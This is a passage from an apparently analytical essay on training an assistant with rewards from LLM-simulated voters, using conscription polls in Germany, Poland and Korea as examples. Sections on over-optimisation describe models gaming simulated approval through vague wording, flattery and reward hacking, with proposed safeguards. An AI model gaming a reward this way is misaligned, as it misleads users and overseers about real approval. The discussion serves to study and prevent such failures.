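Simulated voters probably can't be trusted to give the reward on their own. Simulations built from long interviews and surveys of a real person predict many of that person's survey answers, but simulations built from short profiles have missed national opinion by about 30 percentage points. There is much less evidence on whether any simulation would rate a 200-word answer as the real person would. Training makes these weaknesses more serious because it favours the answers simulated voters rate highly, including those they overrate.

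### Accuracy about individuals and about shares

A simulated population can predict most individuals' opinions correctly and still get the country's split of opinion wrong. If 60% of real people oppose military service, while 30% and 10% give two other answers, a simulation in which everyone opposes it would be right about 60% of individuals but would show a unanimous country. Even getting the share of each answer right isn't enough for rules that protect groups, because those rules also depend on which people agree with each other.

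*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes between finding the shares by adding up the replies of many simulated individuals and asking a model to estimate the distribution directly. A direct estimate would be enough to check a claim such as "six in ten oppose it", but most voting rules need individual ballots. Sorting free-text replies into categories adds another source of error. In that study, a language model did the sorting, and its agreement with an expert was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

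### What goes into a simulated person

The simplest method is to prompt a general model with a demographic profile. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) found that models given narrative backstories matched Pew Research Center survey results more closely than models given standard persona prompts.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the landmark study of richer profiles. Its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI voice interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants also completed surveys and repeated them two weeks later, which shows how consistent their own answers are. The researchers gave the model different parts of this information, withheld the answers it had to predict, and tested it on 150 questions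 from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
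| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Prompts with demographics alone did hardly better than guessing the most common answer every time. Adding interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between demographic prompts and people's own consistency.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites an earlier result in which interview-based simulations matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own when asked again. Such ratios are less impressive than they sound, since in the current version, guessing the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale.

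Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, about $63,000 in total. A shorter interview might do nearly as well, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript.

A developer can instead build simulated people from what real people have already written. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *HumanLM*, which describes the simulator behind the Reddit routing experiment. They summarised up to 20 of each user's past replies into a profile, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work out the user's beliefs, goals, emotions, values, stance and manner before replying. Another model compared these with the user's real reply and supplied the training reward. Models trained only to imitate users' text copied their tone well but often took the opposite side.

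HumanLM's replies scored an average of 13.2 out of 100 for matching the main points of real people's replies, and 12.6 on political blog posts. These scores are low, though HumanLM beat the rival methods on average. The measure also counts feelings, reasons and style, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the simulated person took the wrong side. In a live test, 111 people wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated replies. They gave HumanLM an average of 6.5 out of 10 for similarity.

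In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a different training target, whether a judge can tell the simulated reply from the real user's. This could reward the wrong thing for voting. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that a model can sound like someone without necessarily deciding as that person would. For example, a model simulating a pensioner could write just like that person and still vote for a draft that person wouldn't choose.

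### Tests against national surveys

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked 640 simulated Koreans to choose between two policies on each of eight questions. Each simulated person had a profile that combined demographics with a written life story. With GPT-6-sol as the model, the share choosing each policy differed from the national survey result by an average of 31 percentage points. On housing, 98% of the simulated people preferred looser income limits for home loans, compared with 53% in the survey.

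With 640 people, independent sampling noise would be only about two points. A rough calculation suggests that the eight gaps are typically about as large as the errors from asking two randomly chosen Koreans each question.

The simulations also lost the variety within groups. With the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, whereas two real people from the same group did so 4% to 8% of the time. The simulations did no better on differences between groups. In 110 comparisons, they got the more supportive group right in 49 and wrong in 51, and showed a tie in the other 10.

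The full life story worked no better than demographics. The average gap was 41 points with no profile, 30 with demographics and 31 with the full life story. Across the six models tested, the gaps ranged from 23 to 31 points.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* reports much better results. On opinion surveys, its system correctly identified the direction of group differences 84.3% of the time, and its predicted distributions were about six points from the real ones. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did about as well when given a few examples. The system had seen surveys from the same families in training, so access to real survey results is a likely reason for the difference from the Korean study, although the countries and questions also differed.

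In the European results, the system missed each group's real answers by 4.5 points on held-out questions, while using the national figure for every group would have missed by only 5.6 points. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing the country's overall opinion. A developer with polling data should probably use it to anchor the simulated population.

### Lost variety, stereotypes and uneven accuracy

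Even accurate simulated people can form a distorted population. Park and colleagues found that the answers of people simulated from demographics varied only 70% as much as those of the real participants. Using interviews and surveys in the simulations raised this to 87%. It also reduced the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology from 0.57 to 0.38, which was still higher than the 0.26 among real participants.

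Simulated opinions thus follow party lines too closely. The simulated views of a conservative pacifist or a left-wing supporter of conscription are likely to be more conventional than the real person's. If many such people disappear from the simulation, a proportional rule has no group to protect, and the representativeness score can still be excellent.

The researchers also checked whether simulated people were closer to their real counterparts or to a prediction based on age, gender, race, ideology and party. People simulated from short self-descriptions were 15.6 points closer to the prediction. Those simulated from interviews and survey answers were 3.6 points closer to the real person.

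Richer information also made accuracy more even between some groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 points with demographics to 5.2 with interviews and surveys, the same as the gap in how consistently members of those groups gave their own answers. Gender gaps were under one point throughout. But the gap between groups with different religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. All the data came from US adults willing to give a long interview in English, so the method could do worse for people who would refuse one or who speak another language.

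### Judging an answer is a different task

Survey respondents choose from a few options, but a voter scoring a draft answer has to read perhaps 200 words, notice what is missing and compare the text with her own view. Real readers also skim, and they may mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) show that success on questionnaires may not carry over to other tasks. They compared simulated people with 473 adults on personality questionnaires, reasoning puzzles and written decisions. The puzzles included trick questions, such as how much dirt is in a hole of a given size. The simulations reproduced the questionnaire traits fairly well, but every person simulated with Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks on the puzzles, even those whose profiles described them as unreflective. With three other models, 49% to 85% of the simulated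 people got full marks, compared with under 10% of real people.

In the written decisions, the simulated people also showed many behaviours far more often than real people did. If they read as carefully as they solve puzzles, they may credit an answer for one sentence about civilian service that a hurried reader would miss. A reward based on their judgments could favour dense text that technically includes everyone.

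Reading arguments may also change simulated people's opinions in unrealistic ways. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated people from the records of real respondents to a 2017 Korean survey about two nuclear reactors. The real panel's support for resuming construction rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after presentations and study materials. After reading short summaries of both sides, the simulated people became less supportive with five of the six models, by up to 28 points. The real panel had more material, so the comparison isn't exact. But a draft answer is also a short summary of arguments, and a simulated voter may start to agree with it just from reading it.

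In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeated 12 human experiments with simulated participants, including a famous one on how framing a choice as a gain or a loss changes people's preferences. The average probability that simulated and real participants supported the same conclusion ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, depending on the model and the profiles. Agreement on effect sizes never exceeded 0.29, where 1 is perfect. Adding backstories raised agreement on conclusions from 0.52 to 0.59 for GPT-5 Nano but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.48 for Gemini 3 Flash.

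Two studies come closer to testing whether simulated people can judge text. Yu and colleagues used them to predict preferences in the *New Yorker* caption contest, and backstories again beat standard prompts, though a caption is much shorter than an answer about conscription. Poole-Dayan and colleagues came closer still by predicting how well people would feel represented, but they had trouble using those predictions to rank the models. A proper test would have real people rate drafts such as W, X, Y and Z, then compare each person's ratings with those of their own simulation.

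### Why more voters may not help

A developer might hope to compensate for inaccurate voters by adding more of them. This works when their errors are independent, because the errors then tend to cancel. When errors are correlated, a standard formula gives the number of independent voters that would provide the same amount of information:

effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. With 300 voters and a correlation of 0.1, the result is 300 / 30.9, or about 10. With 3,000 voters it is still about 10, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ.

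Suppose one simulated vote in four is wrong, and mistaken approvals are as common as mistaken rejections. If the errors were independent, the approval rate from 300 voters would typically be off by about three percentage points, apart from ordinary sampling noise. If the errors had a correlation of 0.1 between voters, it would be off by 16.0 points. Increasing the number of voters to 3,000 would reduce that only to 15.8 points.

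Measured correlations between language models are often higher than 0.1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. Its majority was correct 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error patterns. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct answers.

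Changing the prompt adds less independence than changing the model. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges for labelling products, each a combination of a model and a prompt. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. This is discouraging for a simulated population made from one base model with hundreds of profiles.

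These studies tested models on questions with correct answers, without asking them to play different people. Detailed profiles might make simulated people's errors less alike, but the Korean results suggest that short profiles may make little difference.

Correlated errors are especially a problem for small groups. If the errors of the ten people who want civilian service had a correlation of 0.5, the ten would provide less information than two independent voters. The lowest group rating would then depend almost entirely on how one model simulates that group.

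Some errors that simulated voters share are harmless. If every voter rates every draft two points too high, the excess disappears when the training algorithm compares each draft's score with the average. Shared errors do damage when they favour one kind of draft over another. If the voters consistently overrate cautious wording, for instance, the error won't cancel out over thousands of questions, and the model will learn to write cautiously.

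### How training could win simulated votes and lose real ones

The effect of such errors can be calculated in a simple case. Write a draft's simulated approval as s = t + e, where t is the approval that real people would give it and e is the simulation's error. Suppose t and e both follow bell curves across drafts, and simulated approval is the only reward. Under the training objective described earlier, with β as the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the average gains are

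gain in simulated approval = variance of s ÷ β

gain in real approval = (variance of t + covariance of t and e) ÷ β

If t and e are uncorrelated and have equal variance, half of the gain in simulated approval is real. But if the features that win over simulated voters put real people off, the covariance of t and e is negative. Once its magnitude exceeds the variance of t, further training raises simulated approval and lowers real approval. This could easily happen late in training, after the model has learned the obvious improvements and its drafts differ mainly in tricks that win over simulated voters.

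Vague wording is one likely way to game the reward. "Citizens have important responsibilities to each other" could suit both a supporter and an opponent of conscription. A real opponent may notice that the sentence avoids the question, but an agreeable simulated one may accept it. *OdysSim* (2026) gives some reason to expect agreeableness. When language models simulated customers in retail and airline conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the least realistic, which the paper describes as consistent with the helpful, agreeable manner that assistant training instils. The reactions of *OdysSim*'s own 8-billion-parameter simulator were close to those of real users, so training for realism may help.

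Flattery is another risk. An answer might praise supporters for understanding the sacrifices security requires and opponents for taking freedom seriously, without teaching either group more about the other. If simulated voters respond to compliments more than real voters do, training on their votes will make compliments more common.

If the answering model and the simulated voters share a base model, the voters may favour phrases and structures that the base model tends to produce. The answering model could also exploit this preference, and adding voters with the same base model would only repeat it. Blair and Larson's likelihood scores raised a similar concern about style.

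Letting the model choose its own population is even riskier when simulations are inaccurate, because a poorly simulated population can look unanimous. In the Korean study, 100% of the simulated population preferred flexible working to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% in the survey. An answer that endorsed flexible working might get almost perfect simulated approval but disappoint about four in ten real people. Fixing the population before training, as suggested earlier, prevents the model from choosing such a population.

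### What experiments have found about over-optimisation

People's approval can be exploited too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand from a single camera angle and judged whether it was grasping an object. The system learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to be holding it.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an experiment that is closer to training against simulated voters. An agent learned to carry out tasks for a simulated user, a language model that gave instructions and answered questions. When the user's replies were almost deterministic, the agent's training reward looked like successful learning, but its real ability at the tasks declined. Its ability did not decline when the replies varied more.

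This evidence comes from one simulator, whose users set tasks instead of voting on opinions, but a representativeness reward could produce the same kind of over-optimisation. The earlier coverage experiments showed a milder version, in which answers grew longer without covering more.

A model that shows little reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) at the start of training may still hack often later. *SimHack* (2026) studied models trained on coding problems and found that the initial rate of hacking couldn't reliably predict when hacking would become dominant. Its method learns from a few reference runs and predicts the onset in new runs with reasonable accuracy. A developer who trains many versions of a model could perhaps use the same approach to predict when vague answers or flattery will become common, but would first need a way to recognise them.

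*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats learned simulators and learned reward models as the same problem. In both, a system optimises against an imperfect copy of reality and will find the places where the copy is wrong. The paper proposes training the copy against the behaviour most likely to exploit it, instead of making it accurate only on average. For simulated voters, that would mean training them on real people's reactions to the evasive or flattering answers the model is starting to write.

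### Keeping voters apart from the people consulted

The most basic precaution is to have simulated people who aren't on the slate vote on the answer, but a trick that works on every simulated person with the same base model would work on them too.

A stronger precaution is to keep a second panel, on a different base model, that never contributes to training. If the training panel's approval rises and the second panel's doesn't, the model has probably learned something specific to the first. Wu and colleagues did something similar with the judges that scored HumanLM. They used GPT-5 mini for the training rewards and Claude Haiku 4.5 for testing, and Gemini 3 Pro's ranking of the methods on political posts was consistent with Claude's. HumanLM's advantage therefore did not depend only on its training judge.

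Agreement between panels is weaker evidence than disagreement, because different companies' models can share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

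### Using several base models

Mixing models helps more when the models are unlike each other. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models together gave as much information as 1.9 independent judges. Adding five smaller, less accurate open models raised this to 3.8.

More independence didn't always produce better decisions. On one set of comparisons, the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. On a set about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

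The evidence from simulated people is less encouraging. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report on the experiments with simulated participants, found that neither larger models nor simple combinations of models reliably improved agreement with humans. Using several base models is still a sensible defence against tricks that work on only one of them, but it shouldn't be expected to make each vote more accurate.

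*LOGIGEN* recommends using several base models and more diverse personas for simulated users, but its experiment varied only the randomness of the replies. More randomness could make it harder to exploit one predictable reaction. It could also make a simulated opponent of conscription sometimes vote like a supporter. A developer would therefore have to check that the variation resembles real people's.

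### Penalising uncertainty

A developer could also lower the reward when base models disagree about a draft:

reward = average rating − λ · standard deviation between models

Suppose the same panel runs on three base models. If its average ratings for one draft are 6.4, 6.5 and 6.6, the penalty is tiny. If its ratings for another draft are 5, 6.5 and 8, the overall average is the same, but with λ at 1 the reward falls to about 5.3. Training is then less likely to reinforce a style that only one base model rates highly.

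It is important to measure how much models disagree when they play the same people, not how much the people disagree with each other. Penalizing disagreement between people would count against any answer that supporters and opponents of conscription rate differently, even when that difference is real.

The uncertainty penalty has no effect on mistakes that all the models share. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The judge studies didn't test the penalty as a training reward, so they don't show how much over-optimisation it would prevent.

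### Checking with real people

Only a check against real participants is free of the simulations' errors. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), which presents a trained user simulator, cautions that simulations should not replace real users and that its data are not guaranteed to represent user populations.

A developer can save the model at regular points in training and have both members of the target population and the simulated panel rate the same answers. If simulated approval rises between two points while real approval stays flat or falls, the developer stops training, goes back to the earlier version and repairs the reward. *SimHack*'s results suggest that one check at the beginning isn't enough.

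These checks don't need huge samples. At 60% approval, about 370 randomly chosen people give a 95% margin of error of five percentage points. Wu and colleagues paid participants $9 for a task that took about half an hour, and at that rate one check would cost roughly $3,300 before recruitment fees. But 370 people would include only about 37 from a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and the margin for that group would be about 16 points. A developer who wants to protect such groups needs to recruit extra people from them.

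A developer can use real votes to correct simulated ones as well as to detect problems with them. Suppose simulated approval across all the practice questions is 78%. On a random sample of those questions, simulated voters approve of 75% of the answers and real people approve of 60%. Subtracting the 15-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 63%. This corrects the overall figure but not the ranking of individual drafts, so the developer would also need to retrain the simulated voters on the real ratings. The correction can become outdated as the model's style changes.

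This can save only a limited amount of human feedback. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the trusted data required by more than half. Simulated voters built on the same base model as the answering model may well be no more capable than it is.

Choosing which drafts people check can make better use of their time. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* argues formally for collecting feedback where the learned model's errors matter most. Here, that would mean having people check many of the drafts with the highest simulated approval, since training will produce more like them. A separate random sample would still be needed to estimate overall approval.

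The most informative people to ask, if they consent, are those whose simulations are already voting, because their ratings can be compared directly with their simulations' ratings of the same drafts. A few hundred such comparisons would show which groups the simulations misjudge and whether their errors favour vague drafts. If each person rated several drafts, the developer could also estimate how correlated the simulations' errors are, and therefore how many independent voters 300 simulated ones are worth.

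## Should a model answer with a population's views, and whose?

Even perfectly accurate simulated people would not settle whether an answer should reflect anyone's views, or whose. This section starts with the choice of population because it can reverse which answers receive a higher reward.

### One question, four populations

Suppose a user in Germany asks whether the country should have mandatory military service. In a survey from Bielefeld University (2025), 52% of respondents supported reintroducing it for young people and 31% opposed it. Support was 67% among people over 60 and 32% among those aged 18 to 24. Aletihad's *Survey* (2025) reports a YouGov study in which 38% of 16- to 26-year-olds in Germany favoured general military service and 55% rejected it.

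The table compares three target populations using these figures. The last column shows how many places on a slate of ten each side could claim if everyone on that side approved the same reply.

| Target population | For | Against | One-sided draft with more first places | Places each side can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's country | 52% | 31% | For | 5 for, 3 against |
| The people affected (aged 16 to 26) | 38% | 55% | Against | 3 for, 5 against |
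| A group the user picks (over 60) | 67% | At most 33% | For | 6 for, up to 3 against |

A reward that counts first places would train the model to argue for conscription if the first population were used and against it if the second were. The choice of population also matters for share-matching. An answer that exactly matched the whole country's views, including the share who are undecided, would be 24 points away from the younger group's views, although part of that gap may come from differences between the two surveys.

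It isn't obvious who counts as affected. Young people would serve, but under the law described in *Bundestag approves law for new military service* (2025), only men have to complete the army's questionnaire. In the Bielefeld survey, 59% of men and 47% of women supported mandatory service. Defining the affected group as the young therefore favours opposition, while defining it as men favours support. Employers, taxpayers and people who depend on the army's protection also have a stake. Children do too, but a population of voters leaves them out. The German broadcaster DW mentions a survey in which 53% of 12- to 18-year-olds favoured national service if they could choose the kind of work.

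A developer could count everyone and give extra weight to the people most affected, but this may barely change the result. If 18- to 24-year-olds make up 9% of adults, doubling their weight lowers support in the Bielefeld survey only from 52% to about 50%. The user would learn much more from separate results for the two groups than from a blended figure.

Choosing the whole world as the population changes the content of the answer as well as the balance. Germany has about 1% of the world's people, so a random panel of 300 would include about three Germans, who together would be too few to claim one place in ten. Most of the other voters would know little about the German army, so they would probably rate general arguments about duty and liberty above details such as staffing. They might also take "we" to mean their own country, where opinion could be quite different. In Romania, for example,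 a poll found 49% in favour and 47% against (Dumitrescu, *Nearly half of Romanians say compulsory military service should be reintroduced*). The world seems a better choice for problems that countries share, such as carbon emissions.

### The question matters as much as the population

Two polls of the same country can give opposite results. ČT24's *Většina Poláků je proti obnovení povinné vojenské služby, ukázal průzkum* (2026) describes a July 2026 poll that asked Poles whether conscription should return in view of the international situation, with 37.7% in favour and 51.1% against. A different pollster surveyed Poles in early October and found 48% in favour and 38% against, according to Европейская правда's *Почти половина поляков поддерживает возобновление воинского призыва* (2026). (The published breakdown of supporters adds up to only 46%, so the 48% may be slightly too high.) Opinion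 may have changed in three months, but differences in pollster, method and wording may also explain some of the gap.

Small changes to the policy also affect how many people support it. In the July poll, 76.6% supported compulsory military training for men and women, about twice the share that supported conscription. Anews' *Most Germans back Merz government's proposal on military call-up* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a YouGov poll of 2,387 Germans, in which 62% supported requiring young men to report for assessment and 53% supported conscription if too few people volunteered.

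Sometimes the description of the policy is itself doubtful. The University of Freiburg says that compulsory service for young men has been back in force since January 2026 and reports that 64% of respondents welcomed this. But the law made only a questionnaire and a medical exam compulsory, and service stayed voluntary. A simulated panel told that conscription is back would be judging a different policy from a panel told that young men must have a medical exam.

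Whoever writes the panel's question can therefore influence the reward as much as whoever picks the population. A developer could put several wordings to the panel and train the model to report when different wordings produce different majorities. For Poland, "opinion is divided, and the majority depends on how pollsters ask" would be a more accurate answer than either poll's headline.

### Who should choose

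The developer, the user and the government all have reasons to choose the population badly. A developer might prefer one whose views cause little controversy. A user might pick people who agree with them, and a government has an interest in how an assistant describes support for the government's policies.

The default population matters most, because many users will never change it. One sensible default would be the residents of the place whose policy is in question, even if the user lives in another country, with separate results for any group that would bear an unusually large share of the burden. The developer could publish this rule before training so that outsiders can check whether the model follows it.

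Users should still be able to adjust the population. A 19-year-old in Germany may reasonably want to know what other people her age think, and a Catholic may want to hear from other Catholics. The danger is that a user could pick a friendly group and take its agreement as confirmation. Showing the default result next to the chosen one would reduce that danger. Banning the option would leave the choice entirely to the developer, and users can already ask an ordinary assistant for any group's views.

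Accuracy is a harder problem. Kraiczy and colleagues ask how a router should handle subgroups that are simulated systematically less faithfully than others. If users can pick any group, some will pick one whose simulation the developer has never checked against real people. The model should then warn that the result is unreliable or decline to give figures.

Adjustable populations also change the training. The reward has to score an answer against the population named in the request, so the developer needs to pair each practice question with several populations and compare drafts only when they share both the question and the population. A draft written for young Germans would be compared only with other drafts for young Germans. The model would then learn to represent whichever population it is given, and favoring populations that are easier to represent would not increase its reward.

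### What disclosure achieves

An ordinary assistant's answer about conscription also reflects the views of particular people, including the writers of its training text and the raters who compared its replies, but a user reading a smooth, balanced paragraph can't tell whose views they are. Naming the population gives the user something specific to disagree with. For example, a user who reads "this reflects German adults" can object that most of them are too old to serve.

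Disclosure doesn't remove the developer's influence. Given the German figures, a developer who wanted users to hear mostly arguments against conscription could make young people the default population. But that choice is visible, and an outsider with polling data could check how well the answer fits the stated population, which isn't possible when no population is stated.

With disclosure alone, the label could accurately record who was on the slate but still mislead readers about the answer. A reward based on the population's own votes, or on the accuracy of the stated shares, favors answers that fit the label.

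The other main argument for population-based answers is that they leave users room to decide, which is the aim of *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*. The argument depends on what users do with the answer, and each objection below challenges it.

### Popular views can be badly justified

If 52% of Germans support conscription, that is a fact about German opinion and not a reason to support it. Someone who wants to think the matter through needs arguments, and the most common argument may not be the best.

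A defender of SAGE can reply that simulated people give their reasons as well as their positions. An answer could explain that supporters want larger forces and wider training because of the military threat, and that opponents think modern armies depend on professionals and specialised units. The user can then weigh these arguments without caring how many people hold each one. Someone also has to choose which arguments to include when a question has no answer key, and a population may be a less arbitrary guide than one company's staff.

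This reply works better for the slate than for the reward. Votes measure how much people like an answer or feel that it represents them, so a weak argument with many supporters will usually score higher than a strong one with few. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) cites evidence that language models' summaries capture what many people said but often miss rare, informative contributions. Lazar and Manuali worry that a model summarising a public consultation could overlook one or two brilliant ideas, or a few people's warning that a policy would seriously harm them. A reward that gives each view space in proportion to its support could worsen this tendency.

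The developer can limit the damage by using the population only to check the stated shares and having a separate judge score the arguments, including ones that nobody on the panel made. But someone has to instruct that judge, which gives up some of the independence from the developer that made a population attractive.

### When the majority doesn't carry the burden

With conscription, a majority can impose a duty that it won't have to perform. In the Bielefeld survey, people over 60 were about twice as likely as 18- to 24-year-olds to support mandatory service for young people. The University of Freiburg found a similar gap on general compulsory service, with 56% of people aged 60 and over in favour and 25% of those aged 18 to 30. An answer that accurately represents the country can give most of its space to the views of people who would never have to serve.

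Proportional rules give small groups only limited help. If 18- to 24-year-olds are 9% of adults, they're too few to claim one of ten places on the slate by themselves, even if they all agree. Their opposition to conscription may still reach the slate, because some older people share it. But a 50-year-old who objects to the cost won't describe what a year in barracks would be like at 19.

Some protections shouldn't depend on how many people support them. According to DW, Germans have a constitutional right to refuse to join the armed forces, and soldiers and reservists can also refuse to fight without losing their positions. Objectors don't need majority approval to use this right, and an answer about conscription should mention it even if the panel finds it unimportant. Lazar and Manuali's standard for fair decisions likewise combines majority voting with constitutional limits that protect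 basic rights and persistent minorities.

Defenders of population-based answers can argue that reporting a majority view is different from endorsing it. An 18-year-old who opposes conscription may be better off knowing that most older people support it, since she will have to persuade them. This argument seems right for a single answer, as long as the answer also makes clear who would have to serve. It is less convincing for a reward, because training a model on approval from the whole population may gradually teach it to describe the policy in terms the majority likes.

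The way a simulation describes a minority can also cause harm. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue that more data won't necessarily make simulations of marginalised groups fair, because the records developers would use to check them may themselves be products of discriminatory policy. Once a simulated result enters an official record, developers may use it as a baseline for later models. Luo, Arora and Guirado want developers to check simulations against what the communities themselves report, gather data with those communities' participation, and disclose the variety that the model misses. Where this is impossible, they recommend leaving the group out of the simulation and saying so prominently.

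A representativeness reward can't penalise an answer for ignoring a group that the simulated panel leaves out. If the panel excludes recent immigrants because nobody can simulate them well, the developer would need to recruit real ones to rate the answers, or add a fixed requirement that the model say whose views are missing.

### Can a true statistic steer people?

An answer that gives the majority view may push users towards it, even if its figures are accurate, through the bandwagon effect, the tendency to adopt an opinion because it is popular. If the effect is strong, a system designed to stop developers from steering users would instead steer them towards the majority.

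*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured how much ordinary conversations with language models can influence people's views. The experiment asked 4,088 people in the United States for their views on policy proposals before and after a short chat with a model. The 65 proposals covered 12 topics, including taxes, energy, voting and rules for chatbots. Each participant talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their assigned topic, and the rest talked about travel as a control group.

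The researchers compared the changes with those in four earlier deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens receives balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers measure opinions before and after. Hewitt and colleagues consider this legitimate influence, because participants change their minds after hearing reasons and meeting people who disagree with them.

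About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the chat had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on US political questions and 1.30 on questions about chatbots, though some of that movement is probably ordinary inconsistency between two sets of ratings. The average change on each proposal tended to go in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The control group showed no such association, so discussing the topic seems to have mattered, not just talking to a chatbot. The six models had similar effects, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

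The results on polarisation were less encouraging. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points after the deliberative polls but hardly changed after the chats. Participants' opinions became less spread out in the polls and slightly more spread out after talking to a model, though this increase wasn't significantly larger than in the control group. The researchers suggest that models may agree with users more than real opponents would, but their data don't confirm this.

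None of the models was told to consult a simulated population or report what others thought, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about population-based answers. It can't show whether reported majorities persuade people, or whether hearing from simulated opponents would narrow the partisan gap as meeting real ones did. It also doesn't measure agency, since two people could change their minds in the same direction, one after understanding a new argument and the other after deferring to the model. All the participants were American, and the models date from 2025. Hewitt and colleagues also say that developers shouldn't use the benchmark as a training target, since a model could match the polls' results by very different means.

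The experiment does establish that models can change people's opinions without being instructed to persuade. An ordinary answer is therefore not a neutral alternative to a population-based one, and a fair test has to compare the two.

Such a test could use the Polish polls. One group would read an answer citing the poll with 48% support, a second would read the same answer with the 37.7% figure, and a third would read only the arguments. Both figures are real results from the same country, so the researchers wouldn't need to invent one, and they could show everyone both polls afterwards. If the first group ended up more favourable to conscription than the second, the number itself would have influenced them. Asking participants to explain their views would help show whether they had thought about the arguments or just gone along with other people's opinions.

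Leaving out the figures can also influence users, because they will guess what others think and may guess wrong. Until there is good evidence on how users react, a cautious design would give the arguments first and the share of people who hold each view afterwards, or only on request. A reward that requires every answer to state the majority view would rule out this design. The developer should therefore reward the model for accuracy when it gives figures, not for including them.

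### Simulated people can't take part for real ones

Democracy involves more than finding out what people want. Lazar and Manuali describe six things that it is good for:

- giving citizens equal standing
- making those in power answerable
- letting people take part in public life
- giving losers a reason to accept the result
- letting people change their views by dealing with opponents
- pooling what different people know

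A simulated panel might help with the last of these. It can't give people the experience of taking part, and their views don't change when their simulated counterparts change their minds.

Lazar and Manuali are particularly critical of using models to represent voters, even if the models become accurate. The projects they discuss extrapolate from opinions that people gave at the start, which treats those opinions as fixed. The real people never meet anyone who disagrees with them, so they have no chance to reconsider. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that simulated citizens would be as varied in their thinking as real ones, or come up with the new proposals that political life sometimes produces.

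Their objection to letting models combine opinions is about legitimacy. Anyone who loses a majority vote can see why, but someone who loses out in a model's "consensus" can't inspect how the model reached it, and running the model again might give a different result. This criticism partly applies to representativeness rewards. The developer can publish the ballots and the voting rule so that others can recalculate an answer's score, but no one can trace how millions of such scores shaped the model's next answer.

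The best reply is that an assistant answering one user isn't making a decision for anyone. Lazar and Manuali want to keep language models well away from formal decision-making, but even they think models could be useful in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, talk and form opinions, including in forums that help citizens discover what others believe and value. An answer that describes opinion on conscription belongs in that informal sphere as long as nobody treats it as a vote.

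Simulation can also encourage real participation. A teacher whose students all support conscription could use a simulated objector to start a debate. An official with only three days to consult the public could circulate a simulated discussion and ask the communities concerned what it gets wrong. In both cases, real people respond to the simulation and can reject it. The benefit disappears if the official doesn't ask the communities because the simulated discussion seems good enough.

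If a very large number of people learn about public opinion from one assistant, errors in its simulated population could affect what voters and politicians believe the public wants, even though the assistant has no legal role. A developer could reduce this risk by linking to real polls where they exist and by clearly marking simulated figures as estimates.

### Consent and accountability

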